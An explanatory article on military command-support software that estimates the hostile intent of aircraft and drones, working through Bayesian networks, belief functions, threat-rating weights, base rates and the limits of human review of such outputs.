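# Automated military command-support systems that estimate intent, and the role of human judgement

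## What these systems do and how much they automate

A command-support system is software that gives military commanders or their staff assessments, warnings, rankings or recommendations, but leaves a person to give the order. Armed forces have used such software for decades, above all in air defence, where aircraft and missiles arrive quickly and sometimes many at once. Much of this software only gathers data and displays it on a map. Some also performs intent estimation, which means it calculates what an unknown aircraft, boat or person is probably about to do, based on their behaviour so far and the circumstances. A commander sees the result as a probability, a score or a place in a ranking, and may have only a few minutes to decide whether to believe it.

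In *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) divide the systems by function into descriptive systems, which collect and present past data; predictive systems, which forecast what may happen and how likely it is; and prescriptive systems, which recommend what to do. Many products do more than one of these. Intent estimation is a kind of prediction, but it rarely stands alone because it needs a description to start from and is usually used to make a recommendation. Older systems apply rules written by programmers, so the same input always yields the same output. Newer ones, of which the American Maven programme is the best known, use machine learning to extract statistical patterns from large amounts of data, and even specialists may struggle to trace how a system produced a particular output.

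### One aircraft, from detection to order

Suppose a warship is patrolling near a busy coast when its radar picks up an aircraft 40 kilometres away. The aircraft is flying at 250 metres a second, a little under 500 knots, on a course that will pass 5 kilometres from the ship. Either an airliner or an attack aircraft could be flying at that speed. *An Evidential Network Approach Applied to Threat Evaluation in Above Water Warfare* (Hammond, 2017), a report for Australia's defence science agency, describes the next steps on such a ship and which officer usually carries them out.

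The radar and its software first detect an object by separating it from background noise. The software then links successive radar reports into a track, its running record of one object, and uses the track to work out position, altitude, course and speed. The time the crew has left can then be estimated with simple geometry. If the aircraft holds its course and speed and the ship is nearly stationary, the aircraft will reach its closest point of approach in about 159 seconds. If it then turned hard towards the ship, it would need another 20 seconds to arrive. Hammond adds the two figures and calls the sum, just under three minutes, the "time before hit". A pilot who turned towards the ship straight away would arrive in 160 seconds, and a missile could arrive sooner, so the sum is not a lower limit.

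A combat systems officer typically looks after this part of the work, which also includes classification, meaning deciding whether an object is on the surface or in the air and, if it is in the air, whether it is a missile or an aircraft. Identification means deciding whose it is. The usual tool is identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio query that cooperating aircraft answer with a code. A correct code is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but no reply is much weaker evidence that it is an enemy, because an airliner carries no military code and a friendly aircraft may have a broken set. Hammond describes identification as typically a manual decision that also involves the principal warfare officer, who runs the fight from the operations room.

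The next step is to estimate intent, such as whether an aircraft means to attack. Liebhaber and Feher, in *Air Threat Assessment* (2002), drew on interviews and experiments with US Navy air defence staff and found 18 cues they use. The six that carried the most weight were the aircraft's origin, its IFF response, intelligence reports, its altitude, how close it is to a civil air lane, and its radar emissions. Software that estimates intent uses much the same cues.

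The threat rating combines the estimate of intent with an estimate of what the aircraft could do to the ship. It is either a score or a rank among all the tracks on the screen. In Liebhaber and Feher's model, built from officers' judgements, a speed of 250 knots near a coast adds 0.2 to an aircraft's rating, while 500 knots adds 1.8. Land-based air defence works similarly. *Real-time threat evaluation in a ground based air defence environment* (Roux and van Vuuren, 2008) describes a system that gives each aircraft a threat value relative to the ground assets it might attack.

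The software or an officer uses the ratings to recommend a course of action, a candidate plan that a commander can accept or reject. In Hammond's sequence, the recommendation proposes which weapon to use against which target. The options do not include calling the pilot on the radio or waiting another thirty seconds, so an officer who prefers one of those has to decline the proposal. The principal warfare officer then decides whether to order the engagement. If it is ordered, a fire control officer carries it out and assesses its effect.

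### Intent, identity and capability

The steps in this chain rest on very different kinds of evidence. Radar measures an aircraft's position and speed, and a code or a flight plan can sometimes establish its identity. No sensor measures intent, which is in the pilot's head or in the pilot's orders. Knowing the aircraft's identity is not enough to establish intent, because an enemy fighter may be on a routine patrol and its pilot may not yet have decided anything. Hammond calls the determination of intent "largely subjective" and says it depends on the target's behaviour, the geography and the political climate.

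Sensors can pick up signs of intent. For example, a ship's receivers can detect the signal from a fire-control radar, the kind that aims a weapon, and Hammond lists that radar's status among the inputs to an intent estimate. But the receivers detect only that the radar is on. Crews switch on such radars to fire, and also to practise, to intimidate, or to see how the other side responds. Inferring from the signal that a pilot means to attack requires an assumption about how often crews use the radar for each purpose, and somebody has to supply that assumption.

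The adversary can also manipulate the evidence. A pilot who means to attack can make most of the six weighty cues look harmless by climbing to an airliner's altitude, keeping to a civil air lane and leaving the fire-control radar off until the last moment. In a 2025 summary of these systems' limits, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists deception among the causes of skewed data and notes that human behaviour can only be observed indirectly.

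*Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between two kinds of prediction. Software can calculate where a ballistic missile will land, because the missile obeys well-understood physical laws and sensors observe its path directly. The paper argues that systems that try to forecast what an enemy will do next deserve additional scrutiny. It compares such forecasts to predicting the toss of a fair coin. Enough tosses show very precisely that the chance of heads is one half, but they don't help predict the next toss. This comparison perhaps understates how predictable the aircraft is, since a radio reply or a turn away from the ship can shift the odds a long way. It also leaves out a difficulty, because a coin does not adapt to the person guessing. The paper's other example, rock, paper, scissors, is closer to the situation of an officer whose opponent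 knows roughly what the software looks for.

Capability is what an object could do if its crew chose to: the reach of its weapons, the fuel it has left, the damage it could inflict. Sensors help much more with judging capability than intent, and once the defending crew knows the type of aircraft, they can look up most of what it can do. An object can have ample capability without hostile intent, as an allied fighter on exercise does, or hostile intent without the means to act on it, as an angry man in a rowing boat might. *An Application of Evidential Networks to Threat Assessment*, by Benavoli, Ristic and colleagues, defines threat assessment as an estimate of how far an enemy platform poses a threat, based on evidence about its capability and intent. Hammond adds proximity as a third factor.

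A high threat rating may reflect strong evidence of hostile intent, or it may reflect a well-armed aircraft whose intent is unknown. These cases call for different responses, but an operator cannot tell them apart from a single score that combines intent and capability.

### Four stages and a scale

The usual way to describe how much of this chain a machine performs comes from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). The paper divides such tasks into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and acting on it. Each stage can be anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic, regardless of how automated the other stages are.

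One scale for automating the selection of decisions has ten levels. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 4 it suggests one option. At level 5 it carries out that option if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto it. At level 7 it acts and then informs the person, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person.

A fairly modern version of the ship might look like this:

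| Stage | Steps in the aircraft example | What the machine does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Detection, tracking, IFF query | Nearly everything | Adds intelligence reports and radio replies |
| Analysing information | Classification, identification, intent estimation, threat rating | Calculates intent and a rating for every track, and ranks the tracks | Confirms the identity |
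| Selecting a decision | Recommendation, order | Proposes one weapon for one target (level 4) | Accepts, refuses or chooses something else |
| Acting | Launch and guidance | Steers the missile after launch | Carries out the order to fire |

On this ship, a person must order every weapon launch, but software does almost all of the interpreting. It selects and weights the cues, and picks which of perhaps thirty tracks the officer should look at first. The phrase "a human makes the decision" describes both an officer who refuses the software's recommendation, and so exercises real control over the weapon, and one who accepts it and may add very little to the software's assessment.

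Parasuraman and colleagues stress that automation changes people's work rather than just reducing it. An officer who once built up a view of an aircraft from its altitude, origin and behaviour now assesses a view the software has already produced, which is a different skill and not obviously an easier one. The level of automation can also change during a single watch. According to Hammond, warfare officers can run threat evaluation manually, automatically or in some mixture, depending on the number of threats and the time available. Automation is therefore likely to be highest when officers have the least time to check its results.

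### Where decision support ends and autonomous weapons begin

Nadibaidze and colleagues use the International Committee of the Red Cross's definition of an autonomous weapon, which is a weapon that, once activated by a person, selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. It differs from a command-support system in the last two stages of the scheme. Up to level 5, nothing happens until a person approves it, but from level 6 onwards the weapon fires unless someone stops it, so a crew that is distracted or slow in effect consents.

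Intent estimation can fall on either side of that line. The same threat rating that appears on an officer's display could trigger an automatic engagement, and on some ships selecting a mode switches between the two. Loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find something to strike, are also hard to classify. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, a policy brief, notes that crews usually operate them with human approval but that they appear to have the potential to apply force without it. Probasco and colleagues leave out missile guidance and the control of drone swarms because no one is using the software to make a decision.

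The line may matter less than it seems to. *Meaning-less human control*, by Bode and Watts, examines 28 air defence systems, nearly all of which keep a human operator in charge. When the study came out in 2021, Bode said that decades of automation in such systems had gradually diminished meaningful human control in particular uses of force. An essay in War on the Rocks argues, by contrast, that a ship's self-defence system in autonomous mode may do better without a person in the loop against weapons that arrive faster than people can react. The two positions are compatible, and both imply that we can't tell much about what an operator contributes just from the fact that one is present.

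### Errors, and what it takes to catch one

The software can flag a harmless aircraft as hostile (a false alarm) or pass a hostile one as harmless (a miss). Crews make both errors too. Liebhaber and Feher discuss the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, alongside the USS Stark, whose crew failed to recognise an Iraqi attack the year before. Designers can trade one error for the other by moving the decision threshold, the probability above which the system raises an alert. A lower threshold means fewer misses and more false alarms.

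How many alerts are false also depends on the base rate, the share of all such cases that are hostile. If two in every thousand unknown aircraft approaching ships off a given coast mean to attack, the base rate is 0.2 percent. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, starts from that figure. The person using the system can add errors through automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output when other available evidence contradicts it. For example, an officer may accept a "hostile" rating despite seeing that an aircraft is climbing steadily along an air lane.

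Nadibaidze and colleagues report a widespread worry that people in this position become "rubber stamps". For a check to be meaningful, the reviewer needs the time, information, skill and authority to find an error and change the outcome. If any one of these is missing, an error can get through.

Time is the easiest constraint to quantify. If the aircraft kept to its course, the crew had 179 seconds from first detection. Some of that time goes to tracking and identification, and some to the flight of the ship's own missile to its target. The crew must divide the rest between this aircraft and the other tracks on the screen. Hammond accepts that a human in the loop may guard against wrong decisions but adds that the delay may be unacceptable.

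Officers need more information than a threat score, because an officer who sees only "threat: high" can agree or disagree but cannot check the assessment. The recommendations that Liebhaber and Feher collect include showing operators raw data, so that they can verify the assessment, and base rates, so that they can tell how typical an event is. Hammond expects a decision aid to work from essentially the same information as the warfare officer, which would let the officer catch faulty reasoning. But if the track itself is wrong, for example because the software has attached one aircraft's IFF reply to another, the officer and the machine will both be wrong, and only a separate source would reveal the error.

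A skilled operator knows what ordinary traffic off the local coast looks like and how the software tends to fail. The software's failures are harder to learn, because a crew may see hundreds of harmless airliners and never a real attack. CSET recommends thorough training in what a system can and cannot do, with formal examinations for operators who take part in lethal operations.

Authority, finally, is the power to change a decision because of a doubt. The principal warfare officer formally has this power, and legal duties may require that someone does. In practice, it also depends on whether the officer can risk refusing when an aircraft shown in red is approaching the ship and there is a crew of two hundred on board. The doubt also has to reach the officer. An intelligence analyst who notices on another screen that the aircraft matches a scheduled flight can change nothing unless the report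 reaches the warfare officer before the order does and the officer is free to act on it.

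## How a system calculates the probability of hostile intent

Many intent estimators rest on Bayes' rule, and the arithmetic is simplest with odds. If 1 in 20 tracks of some kind is hostile, there are 19 harmless tracks for each hostile one, so the odds of hostility are 1 to 19. Each piece of evidence has a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable that evidence is if the object is hostile than if it is not. To get the posterior odds, meaning the odds after the evidence, the software multiplies:

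posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose the aircraft approaching the warship sends no IFF reply, which has a likelihood ratio of 18, and is on a closing course, which has a ratio of 4. Multiplying the prior odds by both ratios gives 1/19 × 18 × 4, or odds of 72 to 19 that the aircraft is hostile. This is a probability of 72/91, or about 79 percent. These figures are invented for illustration.

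The same calculation is easier to follow with counts. Suppose there are 2,000 tracks, and that 90 percent of hostile aircraft and 5 percent of harmless ones fail to reply, a ratio of 18. Suppose also that 80 percent of hostile aircraft and 20 percent of harmless ones are approaching, a ratio of 4.

| | Hostile | Harmless | Share hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tracks | 100 | 1,900 | 5% |
| No IFF reply | 90 | 95 | 49% |
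| No IFF reply and closing | 72 | 19 | 79% |

The method still works when evidence is missing. If the ship has not yet sent an IFF query, the software leaves that ratio out, and the closing course alone gives odds of 4 to 19, or a 17 percent probability of hostility. If the ship has sent a query and received a correct code, the probability is much lower. On the same assumptions, 8 hostile and 361 harmless aircraft would be closing and reply correctly, so the probability would be about 2 percent.

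The ratio of 18 has the largest effect on the result in this example, and it is probably too high. Benavoli and colleagues suppose that when an aircraft fails to reply, it is non-friendly in only 10 to 30 percent of cases. Non-friendly is a wider category than hostile, but if their range replaces the 49 percent in the table, the closing course raises the probability to between 31 and 63 percent. The multiplication is also valid only if the two cues are independent among hostile aircraft and among harmless ones, and they may not be.

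### Bayesian networks

Real systems use more than two cues, and the cues bear on several unknowns. An aircraft's radar signal is evidence of its type, its type helps indicate whose it is, and both bear on what it may do. A Bayesian network represents these relationships as a diagram in which each node is a variable and each arrow is a dependence between two variables. Each node has a table with the probability of each of its states, given the states of the nodes that point to it.

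*A Tutorial on Bayesian Belief Networks* (Krieg, 2001), written for Australia's defence science organisation, applies the method to target recognition. The network has nodes for a track's category, identity and class. IFF reports, intercepted radar signals and the track's movements enter through evidence nodes. When a report arrives, the software updates the belief at one evidence node, then recalculates the connected nodes in turn until the change has spread through the whole network. An IFF reply mainly concerns identity, but it also shifts the probabilities for class, because some types of aircraft are more common on one side.

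Influence runs both along the arrows and against them, which allows inferences that a simple list of cues does not. Suppose the aircraft in the example has not replied, and a trusted source then confirms that its IFF set is broken. The broken set fully explains the silence. If sets break equally often on hostile and harmless aircraft, the silence is no longer evidence of hostility, and the probability of hostility drops from 79 percent back to 17. The term for this in Krieg's glossary is "explaining away". A system can make this inference only if its designers included a node for broken sets.

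Hammond works through a network small enough to check by hand. It has three nodes: capability, hostile intent and threat. The aircraft is capable with probability 0.9. If it is capable, it has hostile intent with probability 0.7, and if it is not, with probability 0.2. A capable aircraft with hostile intent is certainly a threat. One with intent but no capability is a threat with probability 0.2, one with capability but no intent with probability 0.1, and one with neither is never a threat. Adding up the four combinations gives

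(0.9 × 0.7 × 1.0) + (0.1 × 0.2 × 0.2) + (0.9 × 0.3 × 0.1) + (0.1 × 0.8 × 0) = 0.661

Hammond concludes that the target is a threat with a probability of 66.1 percent, but this is the network's starting point, calculated entirely from the numbers in the tables before anyone has observed anything about the aircraft. If the crew learned that the aircraft was capable, the figure would rise to 73 percent, and if they learned that it was not, it would fall to 4 percent. The network also has an arrow from capability to intent, so a well-armed aircraft counts as both more dangerous and more likely to intend harm. That may be reasonable in a war, when armed aircraft are mostly on missions, but in peacetime it would make every passing fighter look hostile.

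BAE Systems built a Bayesian network for naval use and tried it out with operators. Bladon and colleagues described the model in 2006. It can infer an object's hostility, its platform type and the threat it poses, even when some of the evidence is missing. The model's parameters come partly from data and partly from experts.

It is hard to calculate the probability of hostile intent without mixing recorded frequencies with expert judgement. Krieg distinguishes between classical probabilities, which come from repeated trials, and Bayesian ones, which express how strongly a person believes something and are "properties of the person, not the event". A navy can count how often friendly aircraft fail to answer IFF, or how many airliners stray from their lanes, but it has far fewer attacks to count. Every likelihood ratio compares how often harmless aircraft do something with how often hostile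 ones do it. In peacetime, the figure for harmless aircraft can come from records, while the figure for hostile aircraft is mostly expert judgement, and the resulting percentage doesn't show this difference.

A standard Bayesian network outputs only a probability. Krieg notes that it contains nothing about the user's preferences and leaves the decision to the user. Whether a 79 percent probability of hostile intent is enough to warn an aircraft, or to fire on it, depends on how serious each mistake would be, so someone has to set a decision threshold separately.

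### Leaving some belief on "unknown"

A Bayesian network needs a probability in every cell of every table, even where the experts have no basis for one. It also represents known even chances and complete ignorance the same way, as 50 percent for each of two outcomes. Hammond gives this as a reason to prefer belief functions, the method that Benavoli and colleagues use.

Software that uses belief functions divides one unit of belief, called mass, among "true", "false" and "either", which means unknown. In one of the paper's examples, a sensor suggests that an aircraft is manoeuvring evasively. The model assigns 0.8 to true, 0.2 to unknown and nothing to false, so the evidence supports evasion to a degree of at least 0.8 and possibly as much as 1.

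Experts can also state rules with a range of confidence. Benavoli and colleagues assume that an aircraft that gives a correct IFF reply is friendly or neutral in 95 to 100 percent of cases. Their rule for no reply gives 10 to 30 percent confidence that the aircraft is non-friendly. This range becomes a mass of 0.10 on non-friendly, 0.70 on friendly or neutral, and 0.20 on unknown. The first mass is the bottom of the range, which is what the expert is sure of. The second is the part above the top of the range, which counts against the conclusion, and the third is the width of the range, which represents ignorance. Other rules are much vaguer. One gives 40 to 100 percent confidence that certain aircraft types carry long-range weapons, which leaves a mass of 0.60 on unknown.

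The software combines two pieces of evidence using Dempster's rule. It multiplies each mass from one source by each mass from the other and assigns the product to the possibilities that both sources allow. Where the sources contradict each other, it discards the product. It then scales up the remaining products so that they total 1.

This can produce odd results. The model has a rule for flight plans with the same figures as the one for IFF, so an aircraft that matches no flight plan is non-friendly in 10 to 30 percent of cases. For an aircraft that shows both warning signs, Dempster's rule gives the following:

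| Evidence | Non-friendly | Friendly or neutral | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| No IFF reply | 0.100 | 0.700 | 0.200 |
| No matching flight plan | 0.100 | 0.700 | 0.200 |
| Both | 0.058 | 0.895 | 0.047 |

The 10 to 30 percent figures already reflect how common friendly aircraft are, so combining two of them counts that fact twice and makes an aircraft with two suspicious features come out as less suspicious than an aircraft with one. Bayes' rule avoids this by keeping the base rate separate. If 5 percent of aircraft are non-friendly, and each of two warning signs on its own would raise the probability to 10 percent, the two together raise it to 19 percent.

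The last step is to turn the belief functions into ordinary probabilities, which can guide action directly. The usual method, the pignistic transformation, divides any mass on "unknown" equally among the possibilities. The evasive aircraft, with 0.8 on true and 0.2 on unknown, gets a 90 percent probability of evading. This is convenient, but it removes the distinction between evidence and a lack of information, which was the reason for using belief functions. The model's threat rating runs from 0 to 10, and when the system has no information about an object, each of the eleven ratings gets a probability of 9 percent. A display of the chance of a rating of 5 or more would then show 55 percent. An officer would need to see the unknown mass as well as the final probability to notice that no information supported that figure.

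The model's 13 variables have 2,661,120 possible combinations of values. When Benavoli and colleagues tried to work with all of them at once, their computer had not finished after 48 hours. They then arranged the calculation as a tree, combining a few variables at a time and dropping each one once it was no longer needed. This took three to five seconds on the same computer and gives exactly the same answer as the full calculation would. When a new report arrives, the software recalculates only the branch it affects, which matters if a crew has only three minutes and thirty tracks to assess.

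### Adding up a threat rating

The centre of the model is much simpler than the mathematics around it. Benavoli and colleagues calculate intent and threat by addition:

intent = evasion + 2 × fire-control radar + countermeasures + political tension + non-friendly

threat = intent + capability

Each item in the intent sum is 1 if it is present and 0 if it is not, so intent runs from 0 to 6. Countermeasures include jamming and chaff, metal strips that confuse radar. Capability runs from 0 to 4. It adds scores for weapon range (0 to 2) and how imminent an attack could be (0 to 2), which is judged from distance, heading and speed. A closing course therefore adds to capability in this model, although it was evidence of intent in the Bayes example.

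Here is how the rules would rate four aircraft close to the defended aircraft or ship, if every input were certain:

| Aircraft | Intent | Capability | Threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner during a period of tension | 1 (tension) | 0 + 2 | 3 |
| Non-friendly aircraft, medium-range weapons, radar off, period of tension | 2 (tension, non-friendly) | 1 + 2 | 5 |
| The same aircraft with its fire-control radar on | 4 (tension, non-friendly, radar counted twice) | 1 + 2 | 7 |
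| Allied fighter practising an attack in peacetime, long-range weapons | 3 (evasion, radar counted twice) | 2 + 2 | 7 |

The allied fighter gets the same rating as the non-friendly aircraft that has just switched on its fire-control radar. Identity is worth one point out of ten in this model, so even certain proof that an aircraft is friendly lowers its rating by only one. In the Bayes example, by contrast, a correct IFF reply cut the probability of hostility from 79 percent to 2 percent. The aircraft in the paper's worked sequence is almost certainly following a filed flight plan, which is a strong sign of a friend or neutral according to the paper. Its most probable rating at the end is still 8, because it does not answer IFF, manoeuvres evasively, uses countermeasures and seems to have its fire-control radar on.

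Nobody measured these weights; Benavoli and colleagues say that the right relationship depends on doctrine and rules of engagement, and that they adopt theirs "for the sake of illustration". They also test which inputs matter most by switching three of them on and off. The fire-control radar has the largest effect, which they point out is unsurprising because they gave it double weight. A test like this can show that software follows its rules, but not that a fire-control radar is twice as strong a sign of hostile intent as an evasive turn.

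Such weights can be measured in principle. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition, so a list of points can be a form of Bayes' rule if each cue's points are proportional to the logarithm of its likelihood ratio. Giving the radar twice as many points as evasion then means that its likelihood ratio is the square of evasion's, so it would be 9 if evasion's is 3, or 100 if evasion's is 10. Checking this would require counts of how often hostile and harmless crews do each of these things, and hardly any such counts exist for hostile crews.

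Hammond reran the model and then designed another with different weights. In the new model, capability counts double, "attack possibility" replaces hostile intent, and a third term covers constraints on firing, such as bad weather or the risk of hitting friendly forces. Hammond changed the name because "hostile intent" suggests actual knowledge of what the enemy means to do, whereas "attack possibility" suggests circumstantial knowledge. The total, which can reach 18, is scaled down to a maximum of 10. Signs of intent can supply 60 percent of the maximum rating in the first model but only 39 percent in the second. Hammond also warns that the report's rules are not necessarily the most accurate.

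Less visible choices also affect the result. In Hammond's rerun, an aircraft with every warning sign has a 40 percent probability of getting the top rating, 10. That figure fits a version of the IFF and flight-plan rules in which a missing reply or plan assigns 10 percent to non-friendly and 90 percent to unknown. With the 10 to 30 percent range that both papers print, the probability of a 10 would be only about 5 percent, and 9 would be the most likely rating. An officer would see a high rating either way, but few officers would guess that the probability of a 10 depended on how a programmer had entered the upper end of a range.

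### Inferring intent from a flight path

Small drones usually answer no IFF query and file no flight plan, and a defender may have little to go on except how they move. Some methods therefore infer intent from the trajectory. *Estimation of drone intention using trajectory frequency defined in radar's measurement phase* (Yun, Anderson and Fioranelli, 2023) describes one for sites such as prisons, airports and military bases. The method starts with a list of intentions that are plausible at a given site, such as smuggling near a prison or interference with aircraft near an airport. The paper's simulations use three candidates: taking pictures, smuggling and a kamikaze attack.

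They then work out how a drone should fly on each mission. A drone taking pictures has to come close enough for its camera and fly slowly enough to avoid blur. A smuggler flies low and slowly to protect the package. An attacker flies fast, because speed adds to the damage and makes the drone harder to stop. A computer uses these assumptions to simulate many flights for each mission. It divides the combinations of distance and speed towards the site into cells and counts how many simulated flights pass through each one. It does the same for distance and angle of elevation, and for distance and rate of climb.

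The software converts these counts into likelihoods. Suppose, for illustration, that 300 of every 1,000 simulated attacks pass through the cell for drones 400 to 500 metres away and closing at 20 metres a second, but only 10 of every 1,000 simulated photography flights do. A real drone in that cell would get a likelihood ratio of 30 in favour of attack over photography. For each of the three missions, the software multiplies the likelihoods from the three sets of cells, as if they were independent, and then compares the products.

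The method is fast and, unlike a camera with a narrow field of view, can follow many drones at once. But it can only choose among three candidates, and a hobbyist who has lost control of a drone is not one of them. The link between speed and attack comes from the designers' reasoning about what a sensible attacker would do, not from radar measurements. An attacker who flew low and slowly would look like a smuggler. Yun and colleagues similarly criticise an earlier method for crewed military aircraft, which in effect treats high acceleration as the sign of an attack. They argue that this would not work for small drones, because multi-rotor drones can accelerate sharply on any mission.

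*An Intent Modeling and Inference Framework for Autonomous and Remotely Piloted Aerial Systems* (Kaza, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) defines intent more generally, as a pattern of critical waypoints and a motion process. The waypoints are places the aircraft must pass through to complete its mission, and the motion process describes how it flies between them. In one example, a square map has a protected zone near one corner. A direct attack goes through an approach region and into the zone. A surveillance flight passes through three regions along the edge to get views from different sides. A criminal flight reaches the edge, drops or collects something, and leaves. A harmless flight has no particular mission concerning the zone.

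This definition has practical advantages. An experienced pilot can draw the regions, and a route-planning program can then generate thousands of flights around obstacles as labelled training examples for a neural network. Defenders can also state what they want to minimise. Kaza and colleagues give one formula that penalises each kind of mistake differently, because mistaking an attack for surveillance is worse than the reverse. Another adds a penalty for deciding late, equal to the time taken to decide divided by the time until the drone would enter the zone. Deciding after 10 seconds about a drone that would arrive in 40 adds a penalty of 0.25, multiplied by the weight the defender puts on speed. The penalties for mistakes and the weight on speed are again matters of choice.

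The framework's "mission planner" represents the adversary as the defender imagines it, and this directly affects the simulated data. Attacking drones fly at 15 to 25 metres a second, harmless ones at 5 to 12 and surveillance drones at 5 to 15. A program could identify nearly every attack in that data by speed alone, without using the route, but real attackers need not fly faster than other drones.

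Some researchers define intent more narrowly, as where the drone is going next. A method from the University of Cambridge uses a drone's speed, path and other data to calculate the probability that it will reach a given waypoint, and allows for its intent to change during the flight. The researchers tested the method on real radar data. The narrower definition makes predictions easier to check, because people can see whether the drone reached the waypoint. It also leaves more for a person to work out, such as whether a drone heading for a runway is there because of an attack, a prank or a mistake.

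### Inferring a goal from actions

Another family of methods treats the adversary as someone trying to achieve a goal reasonably efficiently. For each goal on a list, the software rates how sensible the observed actions would be for someone who had it. Actions that would be wasteful for a goal make that goal less likely. A related technique, inverse reinforcement learning, searches for an objective for which the observed behaviour would be the best option, instead of choosing from a fixed list. Kaza and colleagues include a 2023 example for drones in their survey of earlier work.

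In this example, the approaching aircraft from earlier starts 40 kilometres from the ship, on a course that will pass 5 kilometres away. It has two possible goals, to fly over the ship or to reach an airport straight ahead. After 30 kilometres, the aircraft is 10.9 kilometres from the ship. If it turned directly towards the ship now, its whole journey would be 40.9 kilometres, 0.9 more than the direct route. If it continued to the airport, its journey would be no longer than the direct route.

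The weight of the extra 0.9 kilometres as evidence against an attack depends on how efficient the designers assume pilots to be. If they assume that each wasted kilometre halves a route's probability, the path favours the airport by a factor of about 2, which is weak evidence. If they assume that each wasted 100 metres halves it, the same radar track favours the airport by a factor of 512, and the software will all but rule out an attack. A clever attacker would exploit the assumption that pilots are efficient by accepting a detour of less than a kilometre to look like an airliner.

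Designers can add deception to the model, for example by including an attacker who prefers routes that look innocent. An innocent-looking track may then be almost as probable for an attacker as for an airliner, so the likelihood ratio will be close to 1. The software then has to rely on the base rate or on evidence that is harder to fake. I suspect that a ratio near 1 is often correct, but it doesn't much help an officer who has three minutes to decide.

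### What a correct calculation establishes

Given the assumptions of a formal model, anyone can verify that the probability of hostility is 79 percent, that the order in which the evidence arrives does not affect the result, and that a five-second calculation gives the same answer as one that would take days. The model can also help two officers who disagree about whether an aircraft is "probably hostile". They may find that they agree about the evidence and differ only about how common attacks are.

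None of this establishes whether the assumptions are true, as Hammond's report accidentally illustrates. Benavoli and colleagues designed their model for combat between aircraft, with six types of platform numbered 0 to 5. Their rules link types 4 and 5 to long-range weapons. To apply the model at sea, Hammond relabelled the types, so that 0 is a merchant ship, 4 an aircraft carrier and 5 a rigid inflatable boat, but kept the rules essentially unchanged. The naval version therefore associates an inflatable boat with long-range weapons, and the test case for the highest degree of threat uses a type 5 platform. The software still runs, and its output looks reasonable, with most of the probability on the top two ratings.

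A reader can spot that mistake in a minute by comparing the list of types with the rules. A likelihood ratio of 18 that should have been 4 would be much harder to spot, because both numbers are plausible and the calculation runs with either.

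## Formal arguments about what it takes to check a probability

The "79 percent hostile" in the warship example is calculated from a base rate of 1 in 20 and likelihood ratios of 18 and 4, assuming that the missing IFF reply and the closing course are independent cues. An officer can confirm from the radar picture that the aircraft is not replying and is closing, but the screen would not show a mistake in the base rate or in the independence assumption.

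### Base rates and shared causes

Suppose the ship leaves a tense strait, where 1 track in 20 was hostile, for a quiet coast, where 1 in 1,000 is. An aircraft there behaves exactly like the earlier one, and both likelihood ratios still hold. The prior odds are now 1 to 999 instead of 1 to 19, so the posterior odds are 72 to 999, a probability of about 7 percent. Of 100,000 tracks off the quiet coast, 72 of the 100 hostile ones and 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones are silent and closing.

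The two cues are not independent when one cause produces both. An electrical fault might silence a harmless aircraft's IFF set and also make its pilot turn toward the nearest airport, which lies beyond the ship. In the original example, 95 harmless aircraft gave no reply, and 19 of them would be on a closing course if the cues were independent. If faults like this put 76 of them on a closing course instead, 72 hostile aircraft and 76 harmless ones look the same to the officer. The probability that such an aircraft is hostile is then 49 percent, the same as for silence alone. The correct calculation therefore treats the two cues as one, with a ratio of 18.

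| Assumptions | Odds of hostility | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1/19 × 18 × 4 | 79% |
| 1 track in 1,000 is hostile | 1/999 × 18 × 4 | 7% |
| The two cues share one cause | 1/19 × 18 | 49% |
| Both changes | 1/999 × 18 | 2% |

The base-rate error is easier to repair. An officer who knows that the two cues together have a likelihood ratio of 72 can multiply it by the local odds, but one who sees only the final percentage can't make this correction. *ARMD-Predict* (2026), a project that predicts antibiotic resistance before laboratory results arrive, tests this kind of correction for hospitals. If resistance is rarer or more common in a hospital than in the training data, the model's percentages are systematically wrong even when it ranks patients correctly, so the correction substitutes the hospital's own rate. This assumes that the likelihood ratios are the same everywhere,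 which may not be true at sea. For example, silence is weaker evidence of hostility on a coast with many old private aircraft.

The base rate also has to describe the same population that the cues are used to sort. If someone calculated the 1 in 20 figure from approaching aircraft only, it already accounts for the closing course, so multiplying by 4 counts that cue twice.

People rarely get to measure how much damage a wrong base rate does, because they rarely learn which detections were false. Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, found a case where they could. Their detector scanned the price of American stock-index futures for sudden jumps and treated each jump as a sign of an official economic announcement. Published calendars showed which announcements were real. The same detector ran on three sets of dates:

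| Dates searched | Share with a real announcement | Share of detections that were false |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve meeting calendar | 100% | 0% |
| First Friday of each month | 82% | 9% |
| Business days 6 to 16 of each month | about 10% | 82% |

In the third set, 18.3 percent of the detections were real. An analyst who averaged the results for the first two sets would have expected 95.5 percent. Bayes' rule, using the true base rate for those dates, gave 17.7 percent.

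The detector had always been poor, since it accepted about 36 percent of the dates on which nothing happened. Testing it on the Federal Reserve's calendar could not expose this flaw because the calendar contained no such dates. A naval exercise in which most of the unknown aircraft are playing attackers has the same weakness as a test, because software that called everything hostile would do very well. The detector's hit rate also fell from 90 percent on the Federal Reserve's calendar to about 66 percent on the third set of dates, so even the likelihood ratio did not stay the same.

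### Calibration, and how many cases it takes to test

A system is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes occur. For example, about 80 percent of the aircraft it rates as 80 percent likely to be hostile should turn out to be hostile. A calibrated system may still be unable to tell hostile aircraft from others. If 0.1 percent of tracks off the quiet coast are hostile, software that gives every track there a rating of 0.1 percent is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help identify the hostile ones. Calibration also depends on the setting. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) notes that a classifier is unlikely to stay calibrated when the data it receives change.

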